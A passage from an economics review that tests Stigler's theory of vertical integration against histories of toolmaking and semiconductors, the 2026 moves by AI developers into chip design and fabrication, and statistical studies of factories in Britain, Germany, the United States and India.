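- A study of Canadian census data from 1973 to 1997 found that firms and plants became more specialized as markets grew. Specialization in particular commodities increased faster after 1988, which the study attributed to freer trade in North America.
- Robert Feenstra, an economist who reviewed trade statistics in 1998, concluded that companies were contracting out more of their production as world markets became more integrated.
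- In 2002 IBM, which had created the dominant standard for personal computers, sold all its American computer assembly operations to the contract manufacturer Sanmina-SCI.

The Canadian result is the best of these for a theory about market size, because a change in trade policy enlarged the market without any change in technology. But it mainly concerns how many products a firm made, whereas vertical integration concerns how many stages of production it carried out. Langlois says he aims to explain the recent disintegration, not to document it, and much of his other evidence consists of examples like IBM. He also doesn't propose a way to measure the urgency of buffering. Without one, he can attribute a period of integration to high urgency and a period of disintegration to a fall in urgency, so the graph is easier to fit to history than to test.

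The newer suppliers are also less specialized than the firms in Birmingham's gun trade. Flextronics, another contract manufacturer, assembles almost any electronic device, so it can replace a customer whose product fails with one whose product sells. Langlois compares such firms to the general merchants of the early nineteenth century. They also resemble Brown and Sharpe, which survived the collapse of the bicycle boom because it could sell the same tools to other industries.

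### How much of Stigler's sequence survives

The histories best support Stigler's claim that firms tend to hand a stage of production to specialists once enough users can share them. Toolmaking is the clearest example, and it also shows that the users can belong to different industries. His claim that young industries make their own inputs holds only when they need things that nobody else makes. Cotton mills had to build their own machines, but the first car makers could buy nearly everything they needed.

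His prediction for growing industries is least accurate over short periods. Ford and Swift integrated during rapid growth, while they were changing how they made and sold their products. Disintegration came later, sometimes many decades later. Comparing the American car industry in 1905 and 1925 suggests that growth causes integration, while comparing 1925 and 2000 suggests the opposite. Chandler and Langlois disagree more about which of these periods is normal than about the facts, and a single country's history can't settle that.

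These histories contain little evidence that declining industries bring stages of production back in-house. When demand for bicycles fell after 1900, some manufacturers switched to making cars instead of reintegrating. The best example of reintegration is the Swiss watch industry, which Langlois mentions in passing. Japanese electronic watches had made Swiss watchmakers' skills largely obsolete, and in the 1980s Nicolas Hayek combined what was left of the fragmented industry into a large integrated company. This fits Stigler's prediction that declining industries reintegrate, but Langlois explains it by Hayek's need to reorganize many stages quickly. Swift had integrated for the same reason a century earlier, in a growing industry.

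## Semiconductors and AI hardware from the 1950s to 2026

A chip begins as a wafer, a disk of very pure silicon. A furnace grows an insulating layer of oxide on it, and another machine coats the oxide with a light-sensitive film. In lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto the film. Chemicals then strip away the film and the oxide along the pattern, and impurities added to the bare silicon make it conduct electricity. Each step needs its own kind of machine, so a company can design the pattern without owning the machines, or build the machines without making chips. In the 1950s the leading companies did all of this themselves.

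### Furnaces that nobody would sell

*Semiconductors*, by Macher, Mowery and Di Minin, reports that for about the first twenty years of the industry, AT&T and IBM designed their own components, built most of the equipment for making them, and used them in their own computers. Younger companies also built their own equipment, though not always by choice. Julius Blank, one of the eight engineers who founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957, needed larger and sturdier furnaces than laboratories used. He visited several manufacturers, who told him the market wasn't big enough. Blank later said they had been right about the market, and Fairchild made its own furnaces for a long time.

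Pillai collected this and similar recollections in *The Emergence of Tools Suppliers in the Semiconductor Industry* to test Stigler's theory. They are unusually direct evidence for it, because the potential suppliers gave the size of the market as their reason. They also help separate the effect of small scale from that of novelty. Furnace makers presumably knew how to build better furnaces, but they didn't expect to sell enough of them. The evidence is weaker because it comes from interviews with successful pioneers, some conducted half a century after the events.

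Specialist toolmakers appeared by the early 1960s, often with help from their customers. Arthur Lasch, a technician at Fairchild, made glass parts for the company in his spare time, improved its furnace design, and began selling furnaces through his own firm, Electroglas. Kulicke and Soffa was a two-man workshop near a site of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and had earlier made machines for putting string handles on paper bags, among other products. It built custom fixtures for Bell Labs, then sold copies to visitors who had come to learn about the transistor. Applied Materials, later one of the largest toolmakers, was founded in 1967.

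Chip makers even shared designs with these suppliers, who could then sell the equipment to the chip makers' competitors. Texas Instruments invented furnace features and let a furnace maker sell them to other customers. AT&T licensed its electron-beam mask-making machine to two suppliers, although it expected to need many of the machines itself. When Gordon Moore and his partners founded Intel, they decided not to make any equipment. Moore thought a company selling to a broad market would do a better job than an in-house department.

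Pillai explains this generosity by looking at who benefits from research. As the number of chip makers grows, each gains less from developing a better tool, while a toolmaker gains more because it has more customers. The toolmaker therefore spends more on research, and chip makers may do well to help it start even if its first tools cost more than their own. Helping toolmakers start was also a practical solution to the problem in de Fontenay and Hogendorn's model, where buyers and specialists wait for each other.

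Toolmakers' sales grew from about $0.3 billion in 1974 to $34 billion in 2013, and by then chip makers such as Intel had stopped making their own tools. The change took decades, and in 1979 the largest toolmaker, with sales of $114.4 million, was still a unit of Fairchild, according to figures in *Capabilities and Vertical Disintegration in Process Technology* (Langlois, 1992). Like Brown and Sharpe, Fairchild sold tools and also used them to make other products.

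American toolmakers lost ground to competitors despite their specialization, falling from nine of the ten largest in 1979 to four in 1989. Researchers at Berkeley attributed this to the separation of American chip makers from their suppliers, since Japanese firms coordinated more closely. Langlois replied that common standards for how machines fit together could let small firms coordinate without merging. Applied Materials rose from third place to second between 1990 and 1991, but one company's sales in one year are weak evidence for Langlois's argument.

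### How design separated from manufacture

Chip design was harder to separate from manufacturing than toolmaking was, because a chip's layout depended on the factory that would make it. In 1981 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding MOSIS, a service that arranged for factories to make chips designed by students, researchers and small companies. Designers who followed its rules did not need to belong to the company that owned the factory. Kuan and West (2021), in *Interfaces Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, trace the separation of design and manufacturing to the standard interface these rules created. DARPA worried that there were too few large integrated firms and that their manual design methods could not keep up with increasingly complex chips.

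Companies such as Cadence and Synopsys came to specialize in the software that replaced manual design. Chips that had once needed special manufacturing processes could also increasingly be made with a single process, CMOS, so one factory could serve many kinds of customer, as Brown and Sharpe had done with its lathes.

At first, chip design firms without factories, which became known as "fabless" because they had no fabrication plant, or "fab", rented spare capacity from integrated chip makers. The consultancy Accenture describes Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, as the first "pure-play" foundry, a company that makes only other firms' designs. Fabless firms' share of the industry's revenue rose from slightly under 4 percent in 1994 to over 15 percent in 2004.

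Macher and colleagues give several reasons why chip companies came to specialize in either design or manufacture. A larger chip market let both kinds of specialist reach an efficient scale. Factories became more expensive, so their owners had to make more chips to keep the cost per chip down. Products also had shorter and less predictable lives, which made it risky to build a factory for just one of them. If that product sells badly, the factory stands partly idle, which is costly. A foundry with many customers can use the spare capacity to make another customer's chips.

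A white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) emphasizes the rising cost of chip factories, known in the industry as Rock's law. In the usual version, the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years, so one that cost $100 million would cost $3.2 billion twenty years later. In the make-or-buy condition, a firm gains nothing from sharing a supplier once it needs *F*/*t* units or more. If *F* rises 32-fold and *t* stays the same, this threshold also rises 32-fold, and firms that were once large enough for their own factory no longer are.

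The semiconductor industry is hard to use as a test of Stigler's theory because three changes happened together, and any of them would favor specialists. The market grew enormously, the fixed cost of a factory rose, and standard interfaces made it cheaper to deal with an outside manufacturer. The early toolmakers are better evidence for the effect of market size, because people at the time said that too little demand was the obstacle.

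The separation of design from manufacture was also incomplete. Seventeen years after TSMC's founding, fabless firms still had less than a sixth of the industry's revenue. Macher and colleagues found that keeping design and manufacture together was most valuable for the most advanced products, especially memory chips. *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry* offers a likely reason, which is that sharing a company helps engineers in the two stages when they have to solve problems by talking rather than by exchanging specifications. *The Slowly Changing Structure of the Semiconductor Industry* (2021) contrasts chip firms, which stayed largely integrated, with the networks of separate companies that grew up around the personal computer despite equally rapid technical change.

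Not all industries follow this path as they age. In *Vertical Specialization and Industry*, Macher and Mowery (2004) compared chips and computers, where firms had become much more specialized over the previous decade, with chemicals, where the trend was different. They attributed the difference to each industry's technology and markets as well as its maturity.

### Who does what in late 2026

Companies that develop or run AI systems grew as customers of this specialized industry. Many are now taking on stages they used to leave to suppliers.

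Chip design has attracted the most companies. The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom’s ‘Jalapeño’ AI chip* reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla all have their own AI chips. On June 24, 2026, OpenAI announced its first, Jalapeño, designed to run finished models rather than train them. OpenAI said its own models helped take the chip from design to production in nine months. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was building a design team, which had 15 people by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Meta reportedly planned to put its next AI chip into production in September, and the French developer Mistral was considering making its own.

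These companies have taken over less work than "designing a chip" suggests. OpenAI decided what Jalapeño should do and how, but the chip company Broadcom turned this into a design that could be manufactured and supplied the networking. TSMC reportedly makes the chip, and Celestica, a contract manufacturer, builds the server racks, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, to train its models. Anthropic also said it would keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

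Some developers build data centers too. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, owns the Colossus 2 computing complex. Musk said in November that two of its buildings each held 220,000 Nvidia chips, and that he expected about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there by the end of the year. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Jumps Overnight* reports that SpaceX planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects in the fourth quarter. OpenAI depends more on others and plans to install Jalapeño with Microsoft and other partners from the end of 2026.

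Colossus 2 gets some of its electricity from its own gas turbines. The civil rights organization NAACP has sued, alleging that xAI ran them without the required permits. SpaceX also plans to use gas generators at its proposed chip factory in Texas, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

That factory, called Terafab, is the main attempt by an AI company to make leading-edge chips itself. SpaceX and Tesla announced it as a joint venture in March 2026. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. Construction of the first phase began in October, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*. That phase is expected to cost $16.8 billion, and the whole project could cost up to $119 billion. The owners hope to have a first test chip by mid-2027 and to produce in volume a little over a year later.

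Even Terafab would rely on outsiders for much of its technology. Neither owner has made chips. They are working with Intel to use its manufacturing processes and have asked Japanese toolmakers to deliver machines within months. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* notes that about 70 percent of the planned output is memory, for which the owners have not disclosed a process. A leading-edge factory usually takes at least three years from planning to volume production, and Musk has said there are "big error bars" on the schedule.

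TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on October 15 that the company had discussed joining Musk's Terafab but would do so only if it ran the factory. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) describes this as TSMC's first public confirmation of the talks. Musk answered that his companies would build and run the factory themselves, though by November he had reportedly softened his position. The dispute is about who controls manufacturing as well as the supply of chips. TSMC's most valuable asset is its knowledge of how to run a factory, and it has good reason not to teach this to a customer who might become a competitor.

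No AI developer is known to be building its own advanced lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers need to print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. In 1992, Langlois named Nikon, Canon and three American companies as competitors in lithography. The market has since grown much larger and ended up with one supplier at the leading edge, whereas Stigler expected growth to make a specialist industry competitive.

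The table summarizes this division of work.

| Stage | AI and cloud companies that do it or plan to | Main outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a chip's architecture | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla, OpenAI; Anthropic has a team | Nvidia, AMD |
| Leading-edge fabrication | SpaceX and Tesla (planned) | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | None known | ASML |
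| Data centers | SpaceX and the large cloud companies | Cloud companies renting to developers |
| Electricity generation | SpaceX, with gas turbines | Utilities and power companies |

### Why a growing industry is integrating

Taken literally, Stigler's prediction fails here, because demand for AI chips is growing very fast and the companies that use them are taking on more of the stages of making them. But the same growth has created work for new specialists. Broadcom now helps several large companies design custom chips, so OpenAI could order one without first building an organization like Nvidia's. Companies that take on one stage still depend on specialists for the others.

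The sequence also resembles the early car industry, where companies first bought parts from existing suppliers and later began to make their own. In both cases, young firms could at first rely on older industries.

#### High prices and shortages

Stigler accepted that customers may integrate to escape a monopolist's prices, as the German steel companies did when the coal syndicate raised its charges. Nvidia's customers give similar reasons for turning to custom chips, which offer them lower costs and less dependence on one seller. Broadcom's chief executive has said that early samples of Jalapeño cut the cost of running models by about half compared with a typical AI chip. He was describing a product his company sells, however, and OpenAI has not yet published the full technical report it promised.

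Shortages are a weaker explanation for why AI companies design their own chips. Anthropic announced its chip design team as a response to a shortage, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*. But if TSMC's factories are the bottleneck, an OpenAI chip has to compete with Nvidia's for the same limited capacity. A new design eases a shortage only if it produces more computing from each wafer or can be made somewhere else. Anthropic has reportedly talked to Samsung, which could make its chips instead of TSMC.

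A shortage explains Terafab much better. Musk said that existing chip makers could not expand fast enough: "We either build the TeraFab, or we don't have the chips". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports that he also said his companies would keep buying from TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker Micron, and wanted them to expand as quickly as possible. This is closer to Adelman's account of slow suppliers than to Stigler's exceptions, because no law or cartel is known to be holding back production. Suppliers may expect less demand than Musk does. If they expanded and he were wrong, they would bear the cost of an idle factory, so he has to persuade them, pay them to take the risk, or build the factory himself.

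#### Buyers large enough to work alone

Industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. That is $100,000 per chip if spread over 5,000 chips, about $2,300 over the 220,000 chips in one building at Colossus 2, and about $420 over 1.2 million chips. Advanced AI chips typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the largest buyers save very little by sharing a designer with other customers, and even a modest supplier markup can make an in-house design worthwhile.

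This calculation overstates the benefit of in-house design, because it leaves out the cost of new versions every few years and the chance that the company's chip is worse than Nvidia's. But it shows that the benefit depends on both the buyer's size and the supplier's prices. A large buyer would gain little by designing its own chip if its supplier charged only average cost, and a small buyer could not afford to design one even to avoid Nvidia's prices.

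Size also explains why companies have taken on some stages but not others. Several AI developers can afford to spend half a billion dollars on a chip design. A leading-edge factory costs many times more and needs enough orders to stay busy, and a company that built its own lithography machines would have to repeat decades of ASML's work to supply only itself. Terafab's owners reportedly want to process a million wafers a month after 2032, including 700,000 for memory. Samsung's estimated capacity for its main type of memory last year was 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month. If Musk's companies needed that many chips, their demand would match a major supplier's output, and they might gain little from sharing a supplier with other customers.

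#### Needs too new for any supplier

Novelty seems to explain the least about why AI developers design their own chips. They know more than chip makers about how their models will change, so they can design models and chips together. But OpenAI says the Jalapeño chip was built for large language models across the industry. If so, a specialist could sell a similar chip to every developer. Nvidia already has a chip for running models, based on technology it licensed from Groq, another chip designer.

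The case is better for chips that SpaceX wants to use in orbit. Musk said these would be hardened for space and run hotter than ordinary chips, so that satellites could carry smaller radiators. Probably few other customers need such a chip. By itself, that would justify designing the chip in-house but not owning a factory, since foundries make unusual designs for other customers.

#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

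If high prices are the main cause, companies should lose interest in making their own chips when Nvidia's prices fall or AMD becomes a stronger competitor. If size matters more, the largest buyers should continue, and companies should start designing chips roughly when the total saving on the chips they need covers the design cost. Records of purchases and prices would show which matters more, but companies rarely publish them. Google began using its own AI chips in 2015, long before the present shortage, which suggests that shortages are not the whole explanation. Mistral is much smaller than the other companies, so it would be a useful exception to the size explanation if it goes ahead.

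If novelty explains why developers design their own chips, there should be evidence that they first asked suppliers for a particular chip and failed to get it, as Blank did with his furnaces. They should also return to outside designers once those designers have learned what is needed.

The chip industry has already had one shortage that led buyers to invest in manufacturing. Demand boomed from 1993, factories could not keep up, and in 1994 and 1995 fabless companies took on a large share of the cost of new factories. Yet fabless firms' share of the industry's revenue roughly quadrupled over the next decade, so investment during the shortage did not return the industry to its old structure. This favors Langlois's view that firms may integrate only until suppliers catch up.

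Terafab could be a clearer test because it is a far larger commitment than helping to pay for a supplier's factory. If TSMC and others expand and Musk's companies then cancel its later phases or let a chip maker run it, the shortage was probably the main reason for building it. If they keep expanding it when outside capacity is plentiful and cheap, the companies' size is the more likely explanation. Volume production is not due until 2028, so the plans so far are evidence of what Musk expects suppliers to do, but not of whether a buyer can make leading-edge chips more cheaply than TSMC.

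## Statistical tests across industries, years and places

Market growth was only one of several changes in the chip industry that favored specialists. Studies of hundreds of industries or thousands of factories are more likely to separate the effect of market size from the effects of whatever accompanied it in a particular case. But these studies require a measure of how integrated each firm is, and the usual measures can all change even when a firm still performs the same stages of production.

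### Measuring integration

The simplest measure of vertical integration, which Adelman used, is value added as a share of sales. Suppose a café roasts its own beans and sells $100,000 of coffee a year. It buys $20,000 of green beans, spends $70,000 on wages, rent and equipment, and keeps $10,000 as profit. Its value added is $80,000, or 80 percent of sales. If it stopped roasting and paid $30,000 for roasted beans, the ratio would fall to 70 percent, correctly reflecting that the café had become less integrated.

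Suppose the café still roasts, but raises its prices by 20 percent without losing customers. Sales rise to $120,000 and value added to $100,000, so the ratio rises to 83 percent although the café does the same work as before. Subtracting profit from both value added and sales removes this error, since the adjusted ratio is 78 percent both before and after the price rise. The adjustment doesn't help when the price of beans changes. If the price of beans doubles and the café raises its own prices just enough to cover the increase, the adjusted ratio falls to 64 percent.

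Profit margins are a particular problem for testing Stigler's theory. Firms in a new industry can often charge high prices until competitors arrive. Their value added would then start high relative to sales and fall as the industry grew, which would look like vertical disintegration even if no firm had given up a stage of production.

The kind of work also matters, as Barnes's watchmaking example showed, and so does a firm's place in the supply chain. A mine buys few materials because it is at the start of the chain, not because it has taken over its suppliers' work. Lafontaine and Slade used American value-added data to estimate the ratio of transactions inside firms to transactions in markets, and found it was about one third in manufacturing and two thirds in services. An economy that moves from manufacturing to services will therefore appear to become more vertically integrated.

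Dividing purchased inputs by the value of output gives roughly the reverse of this measure and has the same problem with prices. Holmes (1995), in *Localization of Industry and Vertical Disintegration*, used it for American factories and described two further flaws. The census counts an input as purchased if it comes from another plant, even one that the same company owns. If a firm moves dyeing from its knitting mill to another mill it owns, its measured purchases rise even though it still does both stages. The census figure also leaves out business services such as advertising and data processing, which Holmes estimated at 21 percent of the value of all manufacturers' inputs.

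Other studies, such as the one by Acemoglu and colleagues, count a firm as integrated if it owns plants in two industries, one of which supplies the other, even if the plants do not trade with each other.

Atalay, Hortacsu and Syverson (2012), in *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, measured how often plants supply other plants in their own firm. They used US records of about 6.3 million shipments from 1993 and 1997, sent by plants whose owners also had plants in an industry that used the product. They counted a shipment as internal if the firm had a plant in such an industry in the destination's zip code. This rule may overcount internal shipments, because another company's plant can have the same zip code. Even so, about half of the plants had no internal shipments. For the median plant, internal shipments were 0.4 percent of the total by number and less than 0.1 percent by value. Only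 slightly more than 1 percent of the plants shipped solely within their own firm, though these tended to be very large.

Atalay and colleagues suggest that firms own plants in neighboring industries mainly to make wider use of good managers, marketing knowledge and research. After a takeover, plants tended to start making products the new owner already made and shipping to places it already shipped to. This fits their explanation, but a company that bought a plant just to fill its existing orders would produce the same pattern.

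If they are right, most of the ownership links that researchers count have little to do with Stigler's theory, which concerns firms that carry out a stage of production for their own use. But shipping records cover only goods that leave a plant, so they would not show integration within a plant, such as a mill that spins yarn and weaves it in the next room, or an early cotton mill that built its own machines on site.

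Firms can also own some of the assets their suppliers use. *Supply chain resilience via partial integration*, a study of Indian metal fabrication, gives the example of Apple, which often owns critical equipment inside its suppliers' plants. A researcher who recorded only who owns each plant would miss this partial integration.

### Industries over time

An ideal test of the life cycle would follow many industries from birth to decline and record total demand and the number of firms, because the make-or-buy condition depends on both. Arora, Vogt and Yoon (2009), in *Is the division of labor limited by the extent of the market?*, note that Smith's claim is hard to formalize and to test when applied to firms rather than to workers within a firm. Whether the claim holds depends on how one defines the extent of the market.

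A 1984 model by Levy offers one way to make the distinction. Diabate (2006) applied it to data on 41 American food industries from 1967 to 1992, relating integration to demand growth, average firm size, productivity and the concentration of sales among the largest firms. Growth and firm size need separate terms because they can have opposite effects. Some of the estimates compare each industry with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between industries such as meatpacking and baking do not distort the result. But many food industries were already old in 1967, so they are a poor sample for studying young industries.

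Economy-wide trends, such as those in Tucker and Wilder's *Trends in Vertical Integration in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (1977), raise the same difficulty as Adelman's long series. Vertical integration in the United States was fairly stable overall between 1977 and 1997, with a slight fall after 1987, although the economy grew considerably. This doesn't count against Stigler if older industries disintegrated while new, integrated ones appeared.

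#### A U-shaped relationship in Britain

In *U-shaped relationship between vertical integration and competition*, Aghion, Griffith and Howitt (2006) studied pairs of British manufacturing industries from 1980 to 1992. For each pair and year, they calculated the share of firms in the buying industry that also owned a plant in the supplying industry. They measured competition by the entry rate, the number of new firms divided by the number of all firms. The study was meant to compare two theories of hold-up, but its results also bear on Stigler's theory because young and fast-growing industries often attract many new firms.

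In Williamson's theory, more competition makes investments less specific to one trading partner, so integration should steadily decline. Aghion and colleagues used Grossman and Hart's theory to derive a different prediction. Suppose a producer's innovation will earn $100 but needs a component that only one supplier can make. If nobody else wants the component, the two split the $100 equally. If an imitator could earn $60 with the component, the supplier can insist on $60, which gives it more reason to develop the component well. This may also help the producer, whose innovation is worthless without the component. But if the imitator could earn $95, the producer would keep only $5 and have little reason to innovate, so it would do better to own the supplier. Integration can therefore fall as competition increases and then rise again.

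Aghion and colleagues did find a U-shaped relationship between entry and integration. In an estimate that allows for firms' age, size and foreign ownership, integration falls until the entry rate reaches about 21 percent, where it is roughly 1.6 percentage points lower than with no entry. Average integration was just under 15 percent, so the effect is noticeable but not large. In two other estimates, integration does not start to rise until the entry rate exceeds 30 percent. If few industries have entry rates that high, most of the evidence comes from the falling part of the curve, which also fits Stigler's theory. But when they counted only the entry of foreign firms, the rising part dominated.

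Their estimates for the supplying industry fit Stigler's theory less well. Integration became more common as more suppliers entered, at least up to a point, even though new suppliers should make it easier to buy inputs.

Aghion and colleagues warn that they measured correlations, not causal effects. Bresnahan and Levin explain that researchers often treat the number of available suppliers as a fixed condition that firms respond to, but it is partly a result of firms' decisions, as in McLaren's model. A correlation between entry and integration could therefore arise because entry affects integration or because integration affects entry.

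The measured level of integration also depends on how researchers count it. Acemoglu and colleagues found integration in about 0.9 percent of their cases, while Aghion and colleagues found it in nearly 15 percent of theirs, though both used British ownership data. Much of the gap is probably because Aghion and colleagues dropped inputs worth less than 1 percent of a producer's costs and averaged across pairs of industries instead of individual firms.

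#### Germany since 2003

In *Essays in Industrial Organization*, Taleb (2025) used ownership measures to study German manufacturing between 2003 and 2018, including how imported inputs affect a manufacturer's decision to own plants in its supplying industries. He found that when a manufacturer does more research than its supplier, it is more likely to integrate if the domestic input makes up a larger share of its costs, but less likely if the foreign input does. Some estimates lost statistical significance when he changed the method, though their direction mostly stayed the same.

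The result for foreign inputs is what we would expect if access to suppliers abroad enlarges the market. But an input's share of costs does not show how many firms could supply it or how many other firms buy it. A manufacturer might import a large part of its materials from a single foreign company. Taleb's results are therefore better evidence about technology and investment than about Stigler's theory.

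Taleb also cites figures showing that, in the five largest European countries, the share of industries in which four firms controlled at least half of the market rose from 16 percent to 37 percent between 1998 and 2019. Sales can therefore grow without creating more independent buyers to share a specialist supplier, so a test that measured an industry's market only by its sales would be unreliable for this period.

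### Clusters of factories in the United States

Comparing factories that make the same product in different places avoids some of these problems, because in any given year those factories can use much the same technology. If Stigler and Marshall were right, a factory surrounded by others in its industry should buy a larger share of its inputs than an isolated one. Holmes tested this with the 1987 census of American manufacturing and published a later version of the study in 1999.

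Women's hosiery factories, for example, bought more of their inputs where the industry was concentrated. North Carolina had 62 percent of the industry's jobs, and purchased inputs averaged 54 percent of the value of output in factories there, compared with 40 percent elsewhere. Factories in other states generally knitted, dyed and finished the hosiery in one place. Holmes calculated that in North Carolina about a quarter of all pantyhose were knitted in one plant and finished in another.

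Holmes also explained why this difference should appear in some industries and not in others. In his model, a final producer can make any input in-house at a constant but high cost per unit, while a specialist has a lower cost per unit but must also pay a fixed cost. Suppose an extra unit of an input costs twice as much to make in-house as it costs a specialist, and specialists charge 50 percent more than that unit costs them. If an industry needs 10,000 workers before specialists supply every input, the first specialists appear at about 5,600 workers. Below that, each factory makes all its own inputs. Between about 5,600 and 10,000 workers, the range of inputs that factories buy grows steadily with the industry's workforce.

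If the inputs are hard to transport, only the workers in one area count towards these numbers. The industry then tends to cluster, and the few factories elsewhere have to make their own inputs. If the inputs are easy to transport, the whole country is one market. Envelope makers need paper and adhesive, which a factory in Iowa can order as easily as one in New York. The envelope industry had 298 plants in 40 states, and Holmes found little difference between plants with many neighbors and plants with few.

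To see whether this held more generally, he counted how many people worked in the same industry within 50 miles of each plant, using county centers as approximate locations. He then divided 433 industries into a more clustered and a more dispersed half. The table shows how many percentage points higher purchased inputs were, as a share of output, in the clustered half than at plants with fewer than 500 such workers nearby.

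| Workers in the same industry within 50 miles | Difference in purchased inputs |
|---|---|
| 500 to 2,500 | 2.0 |
| 2,500 to 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 5.7 |
| More than 25,000 | 6.6 |

Since purchased inputs average about 50 percent of output, the largest difference is an increase of roughly 13 percent. In the dispersed industries, the differences were close to zero. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the study because it is harder to explain by factors that affect all large clusters, such as higher rents or better roads. However, nearby employment explains very little of the variation between factories, about 0.1 percent in a simple estimate for all industries together.

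Holmes acknowledged that factories the census puts in the same industry may make different things in different places. Dresses made in New York, for example, were more fashion-oriented than those made elsewhere. Factories that want to buy more inputs may also choose to locate near suppliers. In that case, comparing places would still show that clusters offer more opportunities to buy, but it would exaggerate how much a given factory's purchases would change if it moved.

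Workers in related industries nearby made almost no difference. This is consistent with the history of Brown and Sharpe, whose customers came from many industries, because machine tools can be shipped long distances and the census measure covers materials, parts, fuel and contract work but not machinery. A factory could stop building its own lathes and buy them from a specialist without changing its purchased inputs as the census measures them.

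Holmes's study also compares plants rather than firms, and some of the separate knitting and finishing plants in North Carolina may have had the same owner. The study is therefore good evidence that a larger local market leads plants to divide stages more finely, but weaker evidence that separate firms do the work.

### Indian factories that gained or lost demand

A comparison in one year can't show what happens when a particular market grows or shrinks. In *Growth and the Fragmentation of Production*, a draft they describe as preliminary, Boehm and Oberfield (2022) followed Indian factories between 1989 and 2015. They measured each factory's vertical span, roughly the number of consecutive steps it performs.

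Suppose shirt makers as a group spend 70 percent of their materials budget on cloth and 30 percent on yarn, and all cloth is made from yarn. Cloth is one step away from a shirt. Yarn is one step away when bought directly (30 percent) and two when bought as cloth (70 percent), or 1.7 steps on average. A factory that buys cloth has a span of 1, and one that buys yarn and weaves it has a span of 1.7. Unlike value added divided by sales, the span doesn't change if the price of shirts rises, but it can change if input prices do, because Boehm and Oberfield weight each input by its cost.

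Factories in richer districts had shorter spans than others in the same industry, and factories in states that grew faster shortened theirs more. The second effect is very small, with the average span falling by only about 0.04 to 0.05 steps when a state's income per person doubled. Market size may not be the only cause. In *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs*, Boehm and Oberfield found that Indian factories in states with congested courts appear to be more integrated, in industries that rely heavily on inputs specific to one relationship. If richer places also have better courts, buying inputs there may be safer as well as cheaper.

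To isolate the effect of demand, Boehm and Oberfield used India's tariff cuts after its 1991 balance-of-payments crisis. The average tariff fell from 113 percent to about 35 percent by 1997. The cuts varied by product, mainly because the government had set the old rates long before. When a product's tariff fell, its Indian makers faced more competition from imports. Boehm and Oberfield found that factories took on more production steps when demand for their product fell, and gave up steps when it rose.

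This is the best evidence so far for Stigler's prediction about decline, for which the industry histories offered almost no examples. It also counts against Adelman's view that growing firms integrate because suppliers are slow, since Indian factories whose sales grew faster tended to give up production steps. But Adelman was concerned with most of an industry growing at once, and a single factory can grow quickly in an industry that has plenty of suppliers.

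Larger factories were also more specialized. Factories with a span one step longer had sales about 35 percent lower than others in the same industry, district and year. In the worked example, by contrast, larger firms had less reason to buy. Boehm and Oberfield explain their result by the cost of searching for suppliers, since a search is more worthwhile for a factory that will use a lot of the input. This resembles the exception in Limão and Xu's model, where buying has a large fixed cost. A factory that loses sales may therefore integrate because it searches less, whereas Stigler supposed that it integrates because its suppliers have closed.

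Boehm and Oberfield did find signs that suppliers matter too. When a tariff cut reduced sales of one product, the industries that supplied its inputs also lost sales, and so did other industries that bought from the same suppliers. This is Young's process in reverse, because a smaller market for one product makes inputs more expensive or harder to find for others. They note that the economies of scale could arise within the supplying firms or in the industry as a whole.

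These results leave out factories that make more than one product, which are economically important. As in Holmes's study, the unit of analysis is the plant, so a shirt factory that gets cloth from its owner's weaving mill counts as specialized.

### Specialized workers and specialized firms

Several studies of workers support Smith's proposition more clearly, but they do not test Stigler's claim about firms. If a growing town's only hospital replaces ten general doctors with ten specialists, the division of labor increases but the number of firms stays the same.

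Baumgardner found in 1988 that American physicians perform a narrower range of tasks in larger local markets. This is evidence against the stronger versions of Becker and Murphy's argument that market size rarely limits specialization. But the finding doesn't show whether the specialists work in separate practices or for one employer.

Garicano and Hubbard's work on lawyers comes closer to Stigler because it concerns the firms where lawyers work. In larger markets, a larger share of lawyers belong to firms that specialize in particular fields. But a field of law is not a stage of production, and a firm that handles only tax cases may still do everything from finding the client to arguing in court.

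Their research also gives a reason specialists may prefer to share a firm. A client often can't tell which kind of lawyer a problem requires, and a lawyer who would lose the fee by referring the case has an incentive to keep it. Partners who share income should have less reason to do this. Specialists may therefore stay together because it is difficult to refer clients between firms, even when the market is large enough for separate specialist firms.

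Duranton and Jayet (2011), in *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?*, looked at French workers in every kind of industry. In their model, an industry has one central task and several peripheral ones. In a small school, for example, a teacher may also have to register students and arrange the timetable. A specialist would be better at timetabling, but the school doesn't have enough of that work to employ one full-time. Specialists should therefore be more common where there is enough work to occupy them fully.

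They used more than 5 million records from the 1990 census, covering 454 occupations in 360 urban areas. Within each industry, they ranked occupations by national scarcity and then compared cities of different sizes. On average, the share of workers in the scarcest quarter of occupations was 70 percent larger in Paris than in the smallest cities. They allowed for differences in cities' mix of industries, so the result is not simply due to Paris having more banks and fewer farms.

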